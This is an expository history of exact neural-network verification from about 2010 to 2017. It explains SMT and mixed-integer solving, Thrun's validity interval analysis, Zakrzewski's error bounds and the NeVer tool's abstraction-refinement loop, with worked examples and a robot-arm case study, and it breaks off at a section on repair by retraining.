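# Exact Verification of Neural Networks before and around Reluplex, 2010 to 2017

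## What it means to verify a neural network with a solver

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given range. Exact verification gives this task to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical constraints. The solver should end with either a proof that no allowed input breaks the rule or an input that breaks it. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, credits Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella with the first encoding of a network as constraints for this purpose, published in 2010. Their case study used a network with three hidden neurons (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*). By 2017, independent groups had published the verifiers DLV, Reluplex and Planet and were working on networks with hundreds of neurons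 or more.

These rules are narrow. A programmer can check a sorting routine against the definition of sorting, but nobody can write down a definition of "picture of a cat" to check an image classifier against. People can, however, often specify some behaviour that the network must avoid. For example, a network that advises aircraft on collision avoidance should never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

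### Networks as equations

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers, each from the one before, with no loops. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give the equation for one layer of the networks they study. With a general activation function f in place of their particular one, it reads:

Vᵢ = f(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

Here Vᵢ is the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, Bᵢ is a list of constants called biases, and f acts on each entry separately. The first layer holds the input, and the last layer usually omits f. Training sets the weights and biases, so they are known numbers by the time verification starts. If every neuron receives every value from the previous layer, the network is fully connected and is traditionally called a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

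Without f, the chain would collapse into a single linear function. Two choices of f matter for the early verifiers. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), has two straight pieces. A ReLU is in its active phase when it passes its input through unchanged and in its inactive phase when it outputs zero.

A toy network with one input x, three hidden ReLUs and one output y will serve as an example:

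h₁ = max(0, x − 501), h₂ = max(0, x − 502), h₃ = max(0, x − 503)

y = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃

The network's output is zero except between x = 501 and x = 503, where it rises to 1 and falls back to zero. Suppose the rule is that y stays below 0.5 for all x from 0 to 1,000. A tester who tries the 101 inputs 0, 10, 20, ..., 1,000 gets zero every time, yet the network breaks the rule for every x from 501.5 to 502.5. Finer sampling would find this spike but could still miss a narrower one. The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of inputs: trying 101 values for each of five inputs takes more than ten billion runs. Testing can show that a violation exists, but ruling one out on a continuous range of inputs requires a proof that also covers the points between the samples.

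### The verification query

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem as deciding, for a given network N and a condition P on inputs and outputs, whether some x and y satisfy both N(x) = y and P(x, y). To check a rule, the user makes P describe a violation by combining the limits on the input with the negation of the desired output condition. For the toy network, the query consists of the bounds 0 ≤ x ≤ 1,000, the four equations above and the constraint y ≥ 0.5.

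If some x satisfies all of this, the query is satisfiable (SAT), and x is a counterexample showing that the network breaks the rule. If no x does, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), and the rule holds for every allowed input. The query negates the rule because solvers look for one solution at a time, and proving that no allowed input breaks the rule is equivalent to proving that every allowed input obeys it.

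Most early tools accept only linear constraints on inputs and outputs. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, limits each query further, to linear constraints that must all hold at once. Users can still check more complex properties by running several queries. For example, to check that a digit classifier always answers "7" on some set of images, one can run nine queries, each checking whether a different one of the other digits can score at least as high as 7. The same form of query covers local robustness, the property that every input within a given distance of a chosen one receives the same label. Ehlers also points out that users can build more complicated conditions into the network as an extra output neuron.

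### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if every property it declares proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it declares every property in the class it handles either proved or disproved. A verifier can be one without being the other.

Astrée, a program that checks aircraft control software written in C for run-time errors, is sound and incomplete. It replaces the exact set of values that a variable can take with a larger set that is easier to compute, such as an interval. Any property that holds for every value in the larger set also holds for the real program. But the larger set may also contain values that would cause an error but that the real program never produces. Astrée then raises a false alarm, which an engineer has to examine by other means. According to Urban and Miné, it handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms, so an incomplete tool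 can still be useful.

Conversely, a script could run the 101 test inputs above and print UNSAT whenever it finds no violation. It would be complete because it always stops with an answer, but unsound because its answer for the toy network is wrong.

Authors do not all use "soundness" and "completeness" in the same way. Isac and colleagues also count a false SAT as a breach of soundness, while Albarghouthi applies the terms to encodings, calling an encoding sound if it misses none of the network's behaviour and complete if it adds none. The one-sided definition of soundness, which counts only a false UNSAT as a breach, seems more useful for comparing verifiers because a false SAT is much easier for a user to catch. Running the network on the input returned with a false SAT exposes the mistake, whereas a false UNSAT comes with no input to test.

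### How an SMT solver searches

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether a formula that joins arithmetic constraints with "and", "or" and "not" can be satisfied. It pairs a Boolean search engine with a second program for arithmetic. The standard way to combine them is called DPLL(T), after the Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland procedure for Boolean formulas, with T for the added theory.

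The Boolean procedure works on a list of clauses, and at least one member of each clause must be true. Suppose the clauses are "p or r", "not p or q" and "not q or not r". The procedure first tries p = true. Then q must be true to satisfy the second clause, so r must be false to satisfy the third, and all three clauses hold. If a clause had failed, the procedure would have gone back and tried p = false. It alternates between drawing forced conclusions and making choices it may have to undo.

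DPLL(T) first replaces each inequality with a Boolean variable, so that "x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10" becomes "p and q", which the Boolean engine can satisfy by setting both variables to true. The arithmetic solver then checks whether the corresponding inequalities can hold together. These two cannot, so the solver adds a clause forbidding the combination, and the Boolean engine searches again. The loop ends when the arithmetic solver finds that the inequalities can hold together (SAT) or the Boolean engine finds that no assignment satisfies all the clauses (UNSAT).

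For linear constraints, the arithmetic solver is usually a version of the simplex method that Dutertre and de Moura (2006) designed for this role in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*. According to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, it is the core arithmetic module of nearly every leading SMT solver, including Yices, Z3, MathSAT and CVC4. The method keeps a value for every variable so that all the equations hold. Some values may lie outside their bounds, and the method moves those values back within bounds one at a time.

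Suppose s = x + z, where x and z must lie between 0 and 1 and s must be at least 3. All values start at 0. Since s is too small, the solver sets it to 3 and raises x to 3 to keep the equation true. Now x is too large, so the solver lowers it to 1 and raises z to 2. This makes z too large, but reducing it would require lowering s, which is already at its minimum, or raising x, which is already at its maximum. The constraints are therefore unsatisfiable, and the solver reports the three bounds responsible: s ≥ 3, x ≤ 1 and z ≤ 1. Dutertre and de Moura prove that this check always terminates. Backtracking takes little computation because the solver only has to restore old bounds.

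The search runs much faster when the arithmetic solver reports which bounds clash, as a run on the toy network illustrates. Each ReLU enters the formula as an "or". For the first, either x ≤ 501 and h₁ = 0, or x ≥ 501 and h₁ = x − 501. Suppose the Boolean engine first tries the pattern in which only the second ReLU is active. The arithmetic solver finds that x ≤ 501 clashes with x ≥ 502. These bounds come from the first two ReLUs alone, so the new clause rules out their combination whether the third is active or inactive. If the engine next tries making all three inactive, y must be 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.5. With only the first active, x lies between 501 and 502 and y = x − 501, so the solver can return x = 501.5 as a counterexample. If the rule were instead that y stays below 2, every pattern would fail, and together these failures would prove the rule.

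### How a mixed-integer solver searches

Linear programming minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints that must all hold. Solvers do this efficiently even for large problems, but a linear program cannot express a choice between constraints. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can, because it requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 can switch between two alternatives, such as the two phases of a ReLU. Albarghouthi describes MILP and SMT over linear arithmetic as equivalent problems, with the practical difference that SMT solvers can also combine arithmetic with other theories, such as those of text strings or machine integers.

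The usual method for MILPs is branch and bound. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, and solves the resulting linear program. This relaxation admits every real behaviour of the network, along with impossible ones in which a neuron is partly in each phase. For the toy network, the solver could maximise y. If the relaxed maximum is below 0.5, no real input can make y reach 0.5, and the rule holds. Otherwise the solver picks a switch with a fractional value and creates two subproblems, one with the switch set to 0 and one with it set to 1. It solves the linear program for each, discards any subproblem that has no solution or a maximum below 0.5, and keeps splitting the rest. A solution with y at least 0.5 in which every switch is 0 or 1 is a counterexample. If the solver discards every subproblem, the rule holds.

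Both kinds of solver thus divide the query into cases and give each case to a linear method. For ReLU networks, the number of cases is finite. As Ehlers notes, once the solver has fixed the phase of every ReLU, the query becomes a linear program. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of phases. The toy network has eight, four of them contradictory, whereas a network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is why general-purpose solvers ran into trouble as networks grew. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast on every instance is unlikely to exist. In principle, though, a solver that works through all the cases correctly is sound and complete, however long it takes.

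### Why the sigmoid is harder

The sigmoid cannot be divided into finitely many linear pieces because no part of its curve is straight, so case splitting cannot turn an exact query into a linear program. The constraint a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) contains the exponential function, which is transcendental, meaning that no polynomial equation relates its input to its output. The query therefore falls outside both linear and polynomial arithmetic.

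How serious this is depends on whether an algorithm can decide every first-order statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) recount the history of this question in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. Alfred Tarski raised it after proving that such an algorithm exists when the exponential function is left out. In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed that one also exists with the exponential function if Schanuel's conjecture is true. That conjecture, from number theory, implies roughly that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no unexpected polynomial equations. It was still unproved in November 2026, when D'Aquino and Eterović assumed it in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*.

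Isac and colleagues proved that deciding verification queries for a class of networks that includes sigmoid activations is equivalent to answering Tarski's question. They wrote that they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to terminate with a correct answer on networks with smooth activations. Albarghouthi calls arithmetic with functions such as exp undecidable, which is too strong a claim for the exponential alone. Logicians have proved undecidability for a richer language that also includes the sine function.

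There are three partial ways around the obstacle. *Verisig* (2018) proves that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights. Many of the earliest test networks had that shape, but the proof came eight years after the first of them. A second way is to accept a small tolerance δ. The solver dReal, which *Generate and Verify* (2020) describes, divides the space of possible values into boxes, discards those that cannot contain a solution and splits the others until they reach a fixed precision. If it discards every box, the rule holds. If a box survives, the network comes within δ of breaking the rule and may or may not break it. A third way is to replace the curve with boxes around it, for instance by allowing any output from 0.5 to 0.74 when z lies between 0 and 1. The solver then has only linear constraints, and its proofs remain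 valid, but it may return a spurious counterexample, an input for which the real network does not break the rule.

### What "exact" can mean

The literature uses "exact" and "complete" loosely. Urban and Miné classify Pulina and Tacchella's tool as complete, although it replaces sigmoids with piecewise approximations. They also list as complete a method by Osbert Bastani and colleagues that searches only the region in which every ReLU keeps the phase it has at one chosen input. The method misses any violation outside that region, so it is not complete for the original question. Strictly, a verifier is exact for a class of networks and queries if it is both sound and complete on that class, and each of the early tools should be judged by that standard.

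Even a tool that passes usually does so only for real-number arithmetic. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, and Urban and Miné caution that the guarantees of complete methods typically do not extend to it. The solver can also introduce rounding errors. SMT solvers generally avoid them by computing with exact fractions, but Monniaux (2009), in *On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure*, observed that this becomes slow when the constraints are dense, meaning that each involves many variables. Fully connected layers produce dense constraints. Common linear-programming packages are faster because they use floating point, but a rounding error can make them report UNSAT for a satisfiable query.

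## Proving properties of networks before 2010

Researchers were proving properties of trained networks well over a decade before anyone used an SMT solver to verify one. The two main methods came from outside formal verification. One came from attempts to turn networks into readable rules, and the other from an aerospace company that wanted to use networks in flight software.

### Validity interval analysis

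In the mid-1990s Sebastian Thrun, at the University of Bonn, worked on rule extraction, which aims to describe a trained network by if-then rules that people can read. Most methods of the time turned each neuron into a rule. That works when each neuron stands for one clear concept, but ordinary training often spreads a concept over many neurons. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* instead analysed the network as a whole. Its rules have the form "if the input lies in this box, the network outputs class C", where a box sets a lower and an upper limit on each input. To prove these rules, Thrun used a procedure he called validity interval analysis.

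The procedure gives each neuron an interval that must contain its output. This interval starts as [0, 1], the full range of the sigmoid, unless something else limits the neuron. The procedure then shrinks the intervals by removing values that are incompatible with the other intervals.

Each step deals with one layer of weights, which connects a layer P to the next layer S. A neuron i in S computes a weighted sum netᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖxₖ + θᵢ of the outputs xₖ of layer P and applies the sigmoid to it. Only the sigmoid is non-linear, and since it always rises, Thrun could run it backwards: an output between a and b means a weighted sum between σ⁻¹(a) and σ⁻¹(b). The intervals on both layers thus become linear constraints on the values xₖ:

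aₖ ≤ xₖ ≤ bₖ for every neuron k in P

σ⁻¹(aᵢ) ≤ Σₖ wᵢₖxₖ + θᵢ ≤ σ⁻¹(bᵢ) for every neuron i in S

Linear programming tightens the bounds in two phases. In the forward phase, the solver finds the smallest and largest possible netᵢ under all these constraints, and applying the sigmoid to these values gives new limits for neuron i. In the backward phase, the solver finds the smallest and largest possible xₖ for each neuron k in P. A new limit replaces the old one only if it is tighter. Repeating both phases over all the weight layers carries information from the inputs to the outputs and back. The intervals never grow, so the process converges. Maire (2000), in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis*, showed that a single run is enough for a network with one layer of weights and that multilayer networks converge at an exponential rate on average.

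To prove a rule, Thrun negated it, as later verifiers would. He added the condition that the output falls in the range of the opposite class and ran the analysis. If the analysis found an inconsistency, that proved the rule.

One example is a single neuron with output y = σ(4x₁ + 4x₂ − 6), inputs between 0 and 1, and the candidate rule "if x₁ ≤ 0.4, then y < 0.5". Violating the rule requires y ≥ 0.5, which means 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 ≥ 0, or x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. But x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.4, so the rule holds. If the condition is x₁ ≤ 0.7 instead, the rule is false, because x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 1 give y ≈ 0.69. The backward phase narrows x₁ to [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ to [0.8, 1], but the analysis then stops without producing a counterexample.

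The analysis can reject a rule only indirectly, by proving the opposite rule for part of the box. Thrun described two ways of searching for provable rules. The first starts with the most general rules, "everything is in C" and "nothing is in C". When it cannot prove a rule, it splits that rule's box into smaller boxes and tries each one. The second starts with a single training example, whose class the analysis confirms trivially, and enlarges the box around it for as long as the proof succeeds.

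### Where the intervals get stuck

Intervals can remain after the analysis even if no violation exists. Each linear program covers one layer of weights, and only a separate interval for each neuron passes between layers, so any relation between neurons in the same layer is lost.

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and four hidden neurons, two with output σ(4x − 2) and two with output σ(2 − 4x). The output neuron adds them up. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the total is always exactly 2, so the rule "the total stays below 2.5" is true. But the analysis uses only the range of each hidden neuron, about 0.12 to 0.88. Even with one neuron at 0.12, the other three could bring the total to 2.76, so assuming a total of at least 2.5 tightens no bounds, and the process stops immediately without a proof. If the input range is split at x = 0.5, two rounds of tightening on each half lead to a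 contradiction, which proves the rule.

Validity interval analysis is sound but incomplete. Thrun wrote that treating the layers separately makes the refinement overly cautious and can cause it to miss correct rules. He considered replacing linear programming with non-linear optimisation over several layers at once, but warned that efficient techniques of this kind might produce rules that do not describe the network accurately. In 2017, Ehlers's verifier Planet combined a linear relaxation of all the layers into one linear program.

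Thrun tested the method on a network that had learned, from 8,192 examples, to predict the position of the tip of a five-joint Mitsubishi robot arm from its joint angles. The arm stood on a table, and a position was safe if the tip did not go below the table's surface. One proved rule needed only two limits, 90.5° on the second joint and 27.3° on the third, to guarantee that the network would classify a position as safe, and it covered 17.1% of all joint configurations by volume. On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space, the first 100 covered 47.8% and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. (Thrun's text also says that 11 rules covered half the space, which does not fit these figures.) Some of the space must stay uncovered, because no finite number of boxes can fill a region with a curved boundary. The figures do not show how much of the rest was uncovered because the analysis failed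 to prove true rules.

### Bounding the error between test points

Radoslaw Zakrzewski, an engineer at the aerospace company Goodrich, had a more practical problem. Aircraft fuel gauges use look-up tables to convert measurements into a quantity of fuel, and these tables become cumbersome as the number of inputs grows. A small network can replace a large table, but flight software needs approval, and networks had a reputation for unpredictable behaviour. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, showed how to prove that the network's output never differs from the table's by more than a calculated amount. His patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, first filed in December 1999, gives the details. He argued that a trained feed-forward network is a fixed function, even if training is unpredictable, so certifying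 it should be no harder than certifying the table.

The method lays a regular grid over the rectangle of allowed inputs and runs the network at every grid point. It then limits how far the output can move between those points by means of a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that |f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K‖v − z‖ for any two inputs v and z. For a network with one hidden layer, K follows from the weights:

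K = s · Σₖ |cₖ| · ‖wₖ‖

Here wₖ is the list of weights into hidden neuron k, ‖wₖ‖ is its Euclidean length, cₖ is the weight from that neuron to the output, and s is the steepest slope of the activation function (1/4 for the sigmoid).

With one input and a grid spacing of Δ, consider a point x between two neighbouring grid points where the network's outputs are y₁ and y₂. If x lies at a distance d from the first, then f(x) ≤ y₁ + Kd and f(x) ≤ y₂ + K(Δ − d). Averaging the two inequalities gives

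f(x) ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + KΔ/2

and a lower bound follows in the same way. With more inputs, the average runs over all the corners of a grid cell.

The toy network of the previous section, which has a narrow spike between 501 and 503, shows what this method adds to testing. With 1 as the steepest slope of a ReLU, the formula gives K = 4. The 101 test inputs, spaced 10 apart, all returned zero, which proves only that y never exceeds 4 × 10/2 = 20. A spacing of 0.4 requires 2,501 runs. Two neighbouring outputs then average at most 1, and adding the correction of 4 × 0.4/2 = 0.8 gives an upper bound of 1.8, which proves the rule that y stays below 2. The same grid includes x = 502, where y = 1, so it also shows that the network violates the rule that y stays below 0.5.

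To compare the network f with the table φ, Zakrzewski used slopes as well as values. Within each cell,

f(x) − φ(x) ≤ ē + G·D + ½(K′_f + K′_φ)·D₂

where ē is the average error at the corners and G is a bound on how steeply the error rises from the corners into the cell. D and D₂ depend only on the grid spacing, and D₂ shrinks with its square. K′_f and K′_φ limit how quickly the slopes of the network and the table can change. If the network fits the table well, their slopes nearly agree and G is small, so the bound can be tight without a very fine grid.

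The bound on the output requires only that the activation function have limited steepness, but the error bound also requires its slope to change at a limited rate. The sigmoid satisfies both conditions, while a ReLU satisfies only the first because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The interpolated table also has kinks, at the borders between its cells, so Zakrzewski aligned the grid with the table and calculated the table's slopes separately inside each cell.

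In exact arithmetic the method is sound, and a fine enough grid can determine whether a network stays within an output limit, provided the network satisfies or violates that limit by some margin. Like plain testing, however, the method can require too many runs. In *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (2004), Zakrzewski acknowledged that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which restricts the method to problems with few inputs, and investigated a randomised alternative. He had already extended the deterministic method to networks that estimate a quantity from sensor readings in *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (2002). According to the patent, the guarantee for such networks depends on the accuracy of the computer model of the sensors and of the assumed limits on their noise.

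### What certification asked for

Developers of safety-critical software usually have to present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The British Defence Standard 00-55 asked for arguments from analysis as well as from testing, but for neural networks developers mostly had test results. Kurd and Kelly wrote in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003) that analytical certification methods were completely absent and that networks in safety-critical settings were therefore typically restricted to advisory roles. Zakrzewski had in fact published such a method two years earlier, but their reference list does not include it.

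Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria for an acceptable network. It should compute the intended function or a safe part of it, behave predictably and repeatably even while learning, tolerate faulty inputs, and produce no hazardous outputs. They defined a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or target function. They did not supply a method for proving that a network meets these criteria. When the designer can specify the acceptable outputs, the fourth criterion translates directly into a verification query. The first is harder to check because it requires a trusted description of the intended function. Zakrzewski had one in his look-up table, but people often train a network because they have no such description.

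The position had changed little by 2010. Pulina and Tacchella wrote in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* that, with some exceptions, networks were used only in systems at the lowest safety integrity levels. Industrial safety standards define these levels and demand stronger evidence at higher ones. Good engineering practice was enough for the lowest levels, but nobody had an effective way to provide the assurance needed above them.

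### Was the 2010 verification the first?

Pulina and Tacchella also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had previously investigated the formal verification of a "functional" machine-learning technique. They used the word to distinguish networks that map continuous inputs to outputs without memory from the adaptive systems with discrete states that Diana Gordon had studied around 2000. They cite neither Thrun nor Zakrzewski.

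If formal verification means a mathematical proof that a trained network obeys a rule throughout a continuous range of inputs, the claim dates it about fifteen years too late. Thrun had proved such rules for a network that predicted the position of a robot arm, as the network in the 2010 case study did. A longer report of his, listed in the references of *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, is titled *Extracting Provably Correct Rules from Artificial Neural Networks*. Zakrzewski's bounds also count, as does *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (2009), in which de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder used interval arithmetic to find the optimum of a trained network's output over a given input region, with guaranteed bounds. A guaranteed minimum and maximum are enough to prove the property that Pulina and Tacchella checked, which is that the output stays within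 set limits.

A fourth precedent is *Verifying Properties of Neural Networks*, in which Rodrigues, Costa and Siegelmann (2001) applied model checking, an established formal method, to recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back into them. They proved statements about behaviour over time, for example that some sequence of inputs makes a network return to a given state infinitely often. This precedent is weaker because their worked example was a two-neuron network whose weights they chose by hand instead of training it.

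The claim is more defensible if "formal verification" means the verification community's approach. The 2010 tool, NeVer, translated an entire trained network into one logical formula over linear constraints, gave it to a general-purpose solver and automatically refined the translation after a false alarm. No earlier method did this. Thrun's linear programs covered one layer at a time and had no Boolean part, and Zakrzewski's method needed no solver. Thrun's splitting of boxes anticipated refinement, but it divided the inputs and did not change how the sigmoid was treated.

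In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), a survey they wrote with two colleagues, Pulina and Tacchella themselves later dated the first attempts at rigorous verification to the early 2000s, citing Zakrzewski.

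## NeVer and abstraction refinement (2010)

Pulina and Tacchella presented the tool NeVer, short for "Neural networks Verifier", at the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2010. It replaces each sigmoid in a network with a coarser approximation that a solver can handle, and refines that approximation after a false alarm.

### Boxes around the sigmoid

The networks have one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and a single output, which is a weighted sum:

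ν(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ σ(zⱼ) + d, where zⱼ = Σᵢ aⱼᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ

Each input xᵢ lies in a closed interval, and together these intervals form the set I of allowed inputs. The network is safe if

l ≤ ν(x) ≤ h for every x in I

where the user chooses the thresholds l and h. Pulina and Tacchella had in mind quantities for which any out-of-range value is unacceptable, such as the reach of a robot arm or the dose of a drug.

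The replacement for the sigmoid relies on a limit to its steepness. Its slope at z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is largest at z = 0, where it equals 1/4. Over any step of length p, the curve therefore rises by at most p/4:

0 ≤ σ(z + p) − σ(z) ≤ p/4

NeVer divides the z-axis into steps that start at multiples of p. If z falls in the step starting at kp, σ(z) lies between σ(kp) and σ(kp) + p/4, and the abstract neuron may output any value in that range.

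Take z = 0.7 and p = 0.5. Dividing gives 1.4, which rounds down to k = 1, so the step starts at 0.5. Since σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622 and p/4 = 0.125, the abstract neuron may output anything from 0.622 to 0.747. The real neuron outputs 0.668, which is inside the range. (The formula in the paper appears to omit the factor p and use σ(k) for the lower limit. That would give a range from 0.731 to 0.856, which excludes the real value.)

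The curve is almost flat near its two ends, and a single box covers each. The box is [0, p/4] where σ is below p/4, and [1 − p/4, 1] where σ is above 1 − p/4. With p = 0.5, these ends begin at about −1.95 and 1.95, with eight steps between them, so ten boxes replace the whole curve.

On a graph, this abstraction is a staircase of rectangles, although some later papers call it piecewise linear, which suggests sloping segments that follow the curve. Proofs about the rectangles carry over to the real network because every point of the curve lies in one of them. A segment that only passes close to the curve would give no such guarantee. But the rectangles enclose the curve loosely. A straight line between two points of the sigmoid 0.5 apart stays within about 0.003 of it, so a thin sloping band around the line would be much tighter than a rectangle 0.125 high. Halving p halves the height of the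 rectangles but would cut the width of such a band to about a quarter.

For any input, each hidden neuron's abstract output differs from its real output by at most p/4, so the abstract network's output differs from the real one by at most (p/4) · Σⱼ|cⱼ|. If no abstract output can fall outside [l, h], no real output can either, so NeVer's proofs are sound.

### The refinement loop

NeVer uses the solver HySAT. It replaces each sigmoid with a set of cases, such as "if zⱼ is between 0.5 and 1, the neuron's output is between 0.622 and 0.747", so the abstract network is a Boolean combination of linear constraints. According to the University of Oldenburg's *HySAT* page, the solver combines Boolean search with interval-based reasoning about arithmetic. It was designed to check systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour, and it accepts non-linear constraints, including transcendental functions.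 Pulina and Tacchella could therefore have given it the sigmoid directly. They chose abstraction because they regarded theories with transcendental functions as undecidable and expected realistic networks to need too much computation even with rational approximations.

Starting from a trained network, NeVer repeats four steps:

1. It builds the abstract network for the current p.
2. It asks HySAT whether any allowed input can push the abstract output outside [l, h]. If HySAT answers UNSAT, the real network is safe and the loop ends.
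3. If HySAT answers SAT, it returns a witness that gives an interval for each input. NeVer takes the midpoint of each interval and runs the real network on the result. If the real output is outside [l, h], the network is unsafe and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. NeVer divides p by a fixed number r, the refinement rate, and returns to step 1.

A network with a single hidden neuron, ν(x) = σ(x), illustrates the refinement loop. Suppose x lies between 0 and 0.7 and the rule is that the output never exceeds 0.7. The rule is true, since the largest real output is 0.668. With p = 0.5, however, the abstract output can reach 0.747, so HySAT returns a spurious counterexample. Each refinement divides p by r = 1.1, the rate that Pulina and Tacchella used, which lowers p to 0.455, 0.413 and then 0.376. The largest abstract output falls to 0.725, 0.705 and then 0.687, so the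 fourth check proves the rule.

This differs from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), an established technique in program and hardware verification. A CEGAR tool analyses the spurious counterexample to find which part of the abstraction allowed it, then refines that part until the counterexample disappears. NeVer uses the counterexample only as a signal that the abstraction is too coarse. It then shrinks every box of every neuron, including those that did not contribute to the spurious counterexample. Pulina and Tacchella therefore called their method counterexample-triggered abstraction refinement (CETAR).

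The same false alarm can therefore return. In the example, x = 0.7 looks like a violation in three successive checks. Refinement can also create new false alarms. With p = 0.5, the input x = 0.47 belongs to the step starting at 0, and its abstract output cannot exceed 0.625. With p = 0.455, it belongs to the next step, and its abstract output can reach 0.725, which is above the threshold. Pulina and Tacchella state that a smaller p always gives a range inside the one for a larger p. Between the tails, this is true if r is a whole number, because each new step then fits inside an old one, but it is not true for r = 1.1. The boxes still become shorter every time, so the abstraction improves overall.

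### Does the loop always end?

Pulina and Tacchella call their algorithm complete, which would mean that it eventually settles every query. It does settle a query if the rule holds with a margin, meaning that every real output stays at least a distance m > 0 inside both thresholds. Once p is below 4m / Σⱼ|cⱼ|, the abstraction error is smaller than m, and an exact solver must answer UNSAT.

If the real output just touches a threshold, the loop can run forever. In the one-neuron example, suppose the upper threshold is exactly σ(0.7), the network's largest output. The rule holds because the output may equal the threshold. At x = 0.7, the abstract output can be as high as σ(kp) + p/4, where kp is the start of the step containing 0.7. Since 0.7 is less than p beyond kp, σ rises by less than p/4 from kp to 0.7, so the abstract output can exceed σ(0.7) however small p is. HySAT therefore finds a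 violation in every round, but the real network never violates the rule, and NeVer keeps dividing p until the solver becomes too slow to continue.

The algorithm is not guaranteed to reach an answer for unsafe networks either. Near the inputs that violate the rule in the real network, there are usually others that come close to violating it and do so only in the abstract network. Reducing p leaves fewer of these inputs but does not eliminate them, so the solver could happen to choose one as its witness every time. Asking for the input with the largest excess over a threshold, instead of any violation, would solve this problem. As p shrank, the real output at that input would approach the worst real violation and eventually exceed the threshold, confirming that the network is unsafe.

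These arguments depend on the solver looking for a single input. The paper's formal condition instead covers all intervals of inputs, including the whole of I, and combines the neurons' ranges by interval arithmetic. Taken literally, this condition would discard the relations between hidden neurons, as Thrun's validity interval analysis did, and reducing p would not recover them.

### The robot arm

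Pulina and Tacchella tested NeVer on a network for a PUMA 500, an industrial robot arm with six rotating joints. The network has three hidden neurons and predicts the position of the arm's tip along one axis from the six joint angles. The training set had 141 examples from a simulator, all with the tip between −0.35 m and 0.35 m, the range they considered safe for motion. They expected the network never to predict a position outside this range.

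The network was accurate by the usual standards. Pulina and Tacchella estimated its error by leave-one-out cross-validation, training a network on all the examples but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each example. The root mean squared error was 0.024 m and the largest error was 0.123 m. They then ran NeVer with p initially 0.5 and r = 1.1, and widened the thresholds until it could prove the network safe.

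| Thresholds (m) | Result | Loops | Total time (s) | HySAT time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 | 1.01 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 | 2.10 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 | 5.66 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 | 4.99 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The tightest range NeVer could prove was ±0.575 m, about 64% wider than the desired ±0.350 m. It also found a real input that takes the prediction outside ±0.550 m, so the proved limit is at most 0.025 m looser than necessary. Nothing in the cross-validation results had suggested that predictions could go so far out of range.

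The queries closest to the network's true extremes took the most loops, but even 11 loops reduce p only ten times, to about 0.19. Fairly coarse boxes were therefore enough to settle these queries. Finer boxes took much longer to check, as Pulina and Tacchella showed by repeating the easy check at ±0.650 m with smaller starting values of p. With p = 0.5, HySAT took 0.13 seconds and its internal encoding had 599 variables and 2,501 clauses. With p = 0.05, it took 30.26 seconds, more than for all six queries in the table together. With p = 0.005, it took 96,116 seconds, or about 27 hours, and the encoding grew to 50,774 variables and 443,400 clauses.

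The first tenfold reduction in p thus multiplied the solving time by more than 200, and the second by more than 3,000. By the definition of the abstraction, ten boxes cover the sigmoid at p = 0.5 and about 2,700 cover it at p = 0.005, and the solver has to consider combinations of boxes across the hidden neurons. Even a network with three hidden neurons took the solver a day. Pulina and Tacchella concluded that it was better to start with a coarse abstraction and let the loop refine it as needed.

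### Repair by retraining

NeVer can also use its false alarms to improve the network. Pulina and Tacchella suspected that the inputs that caused these false alarms were weak spots of the real network too, and that adding them to the training data would make the network safer.

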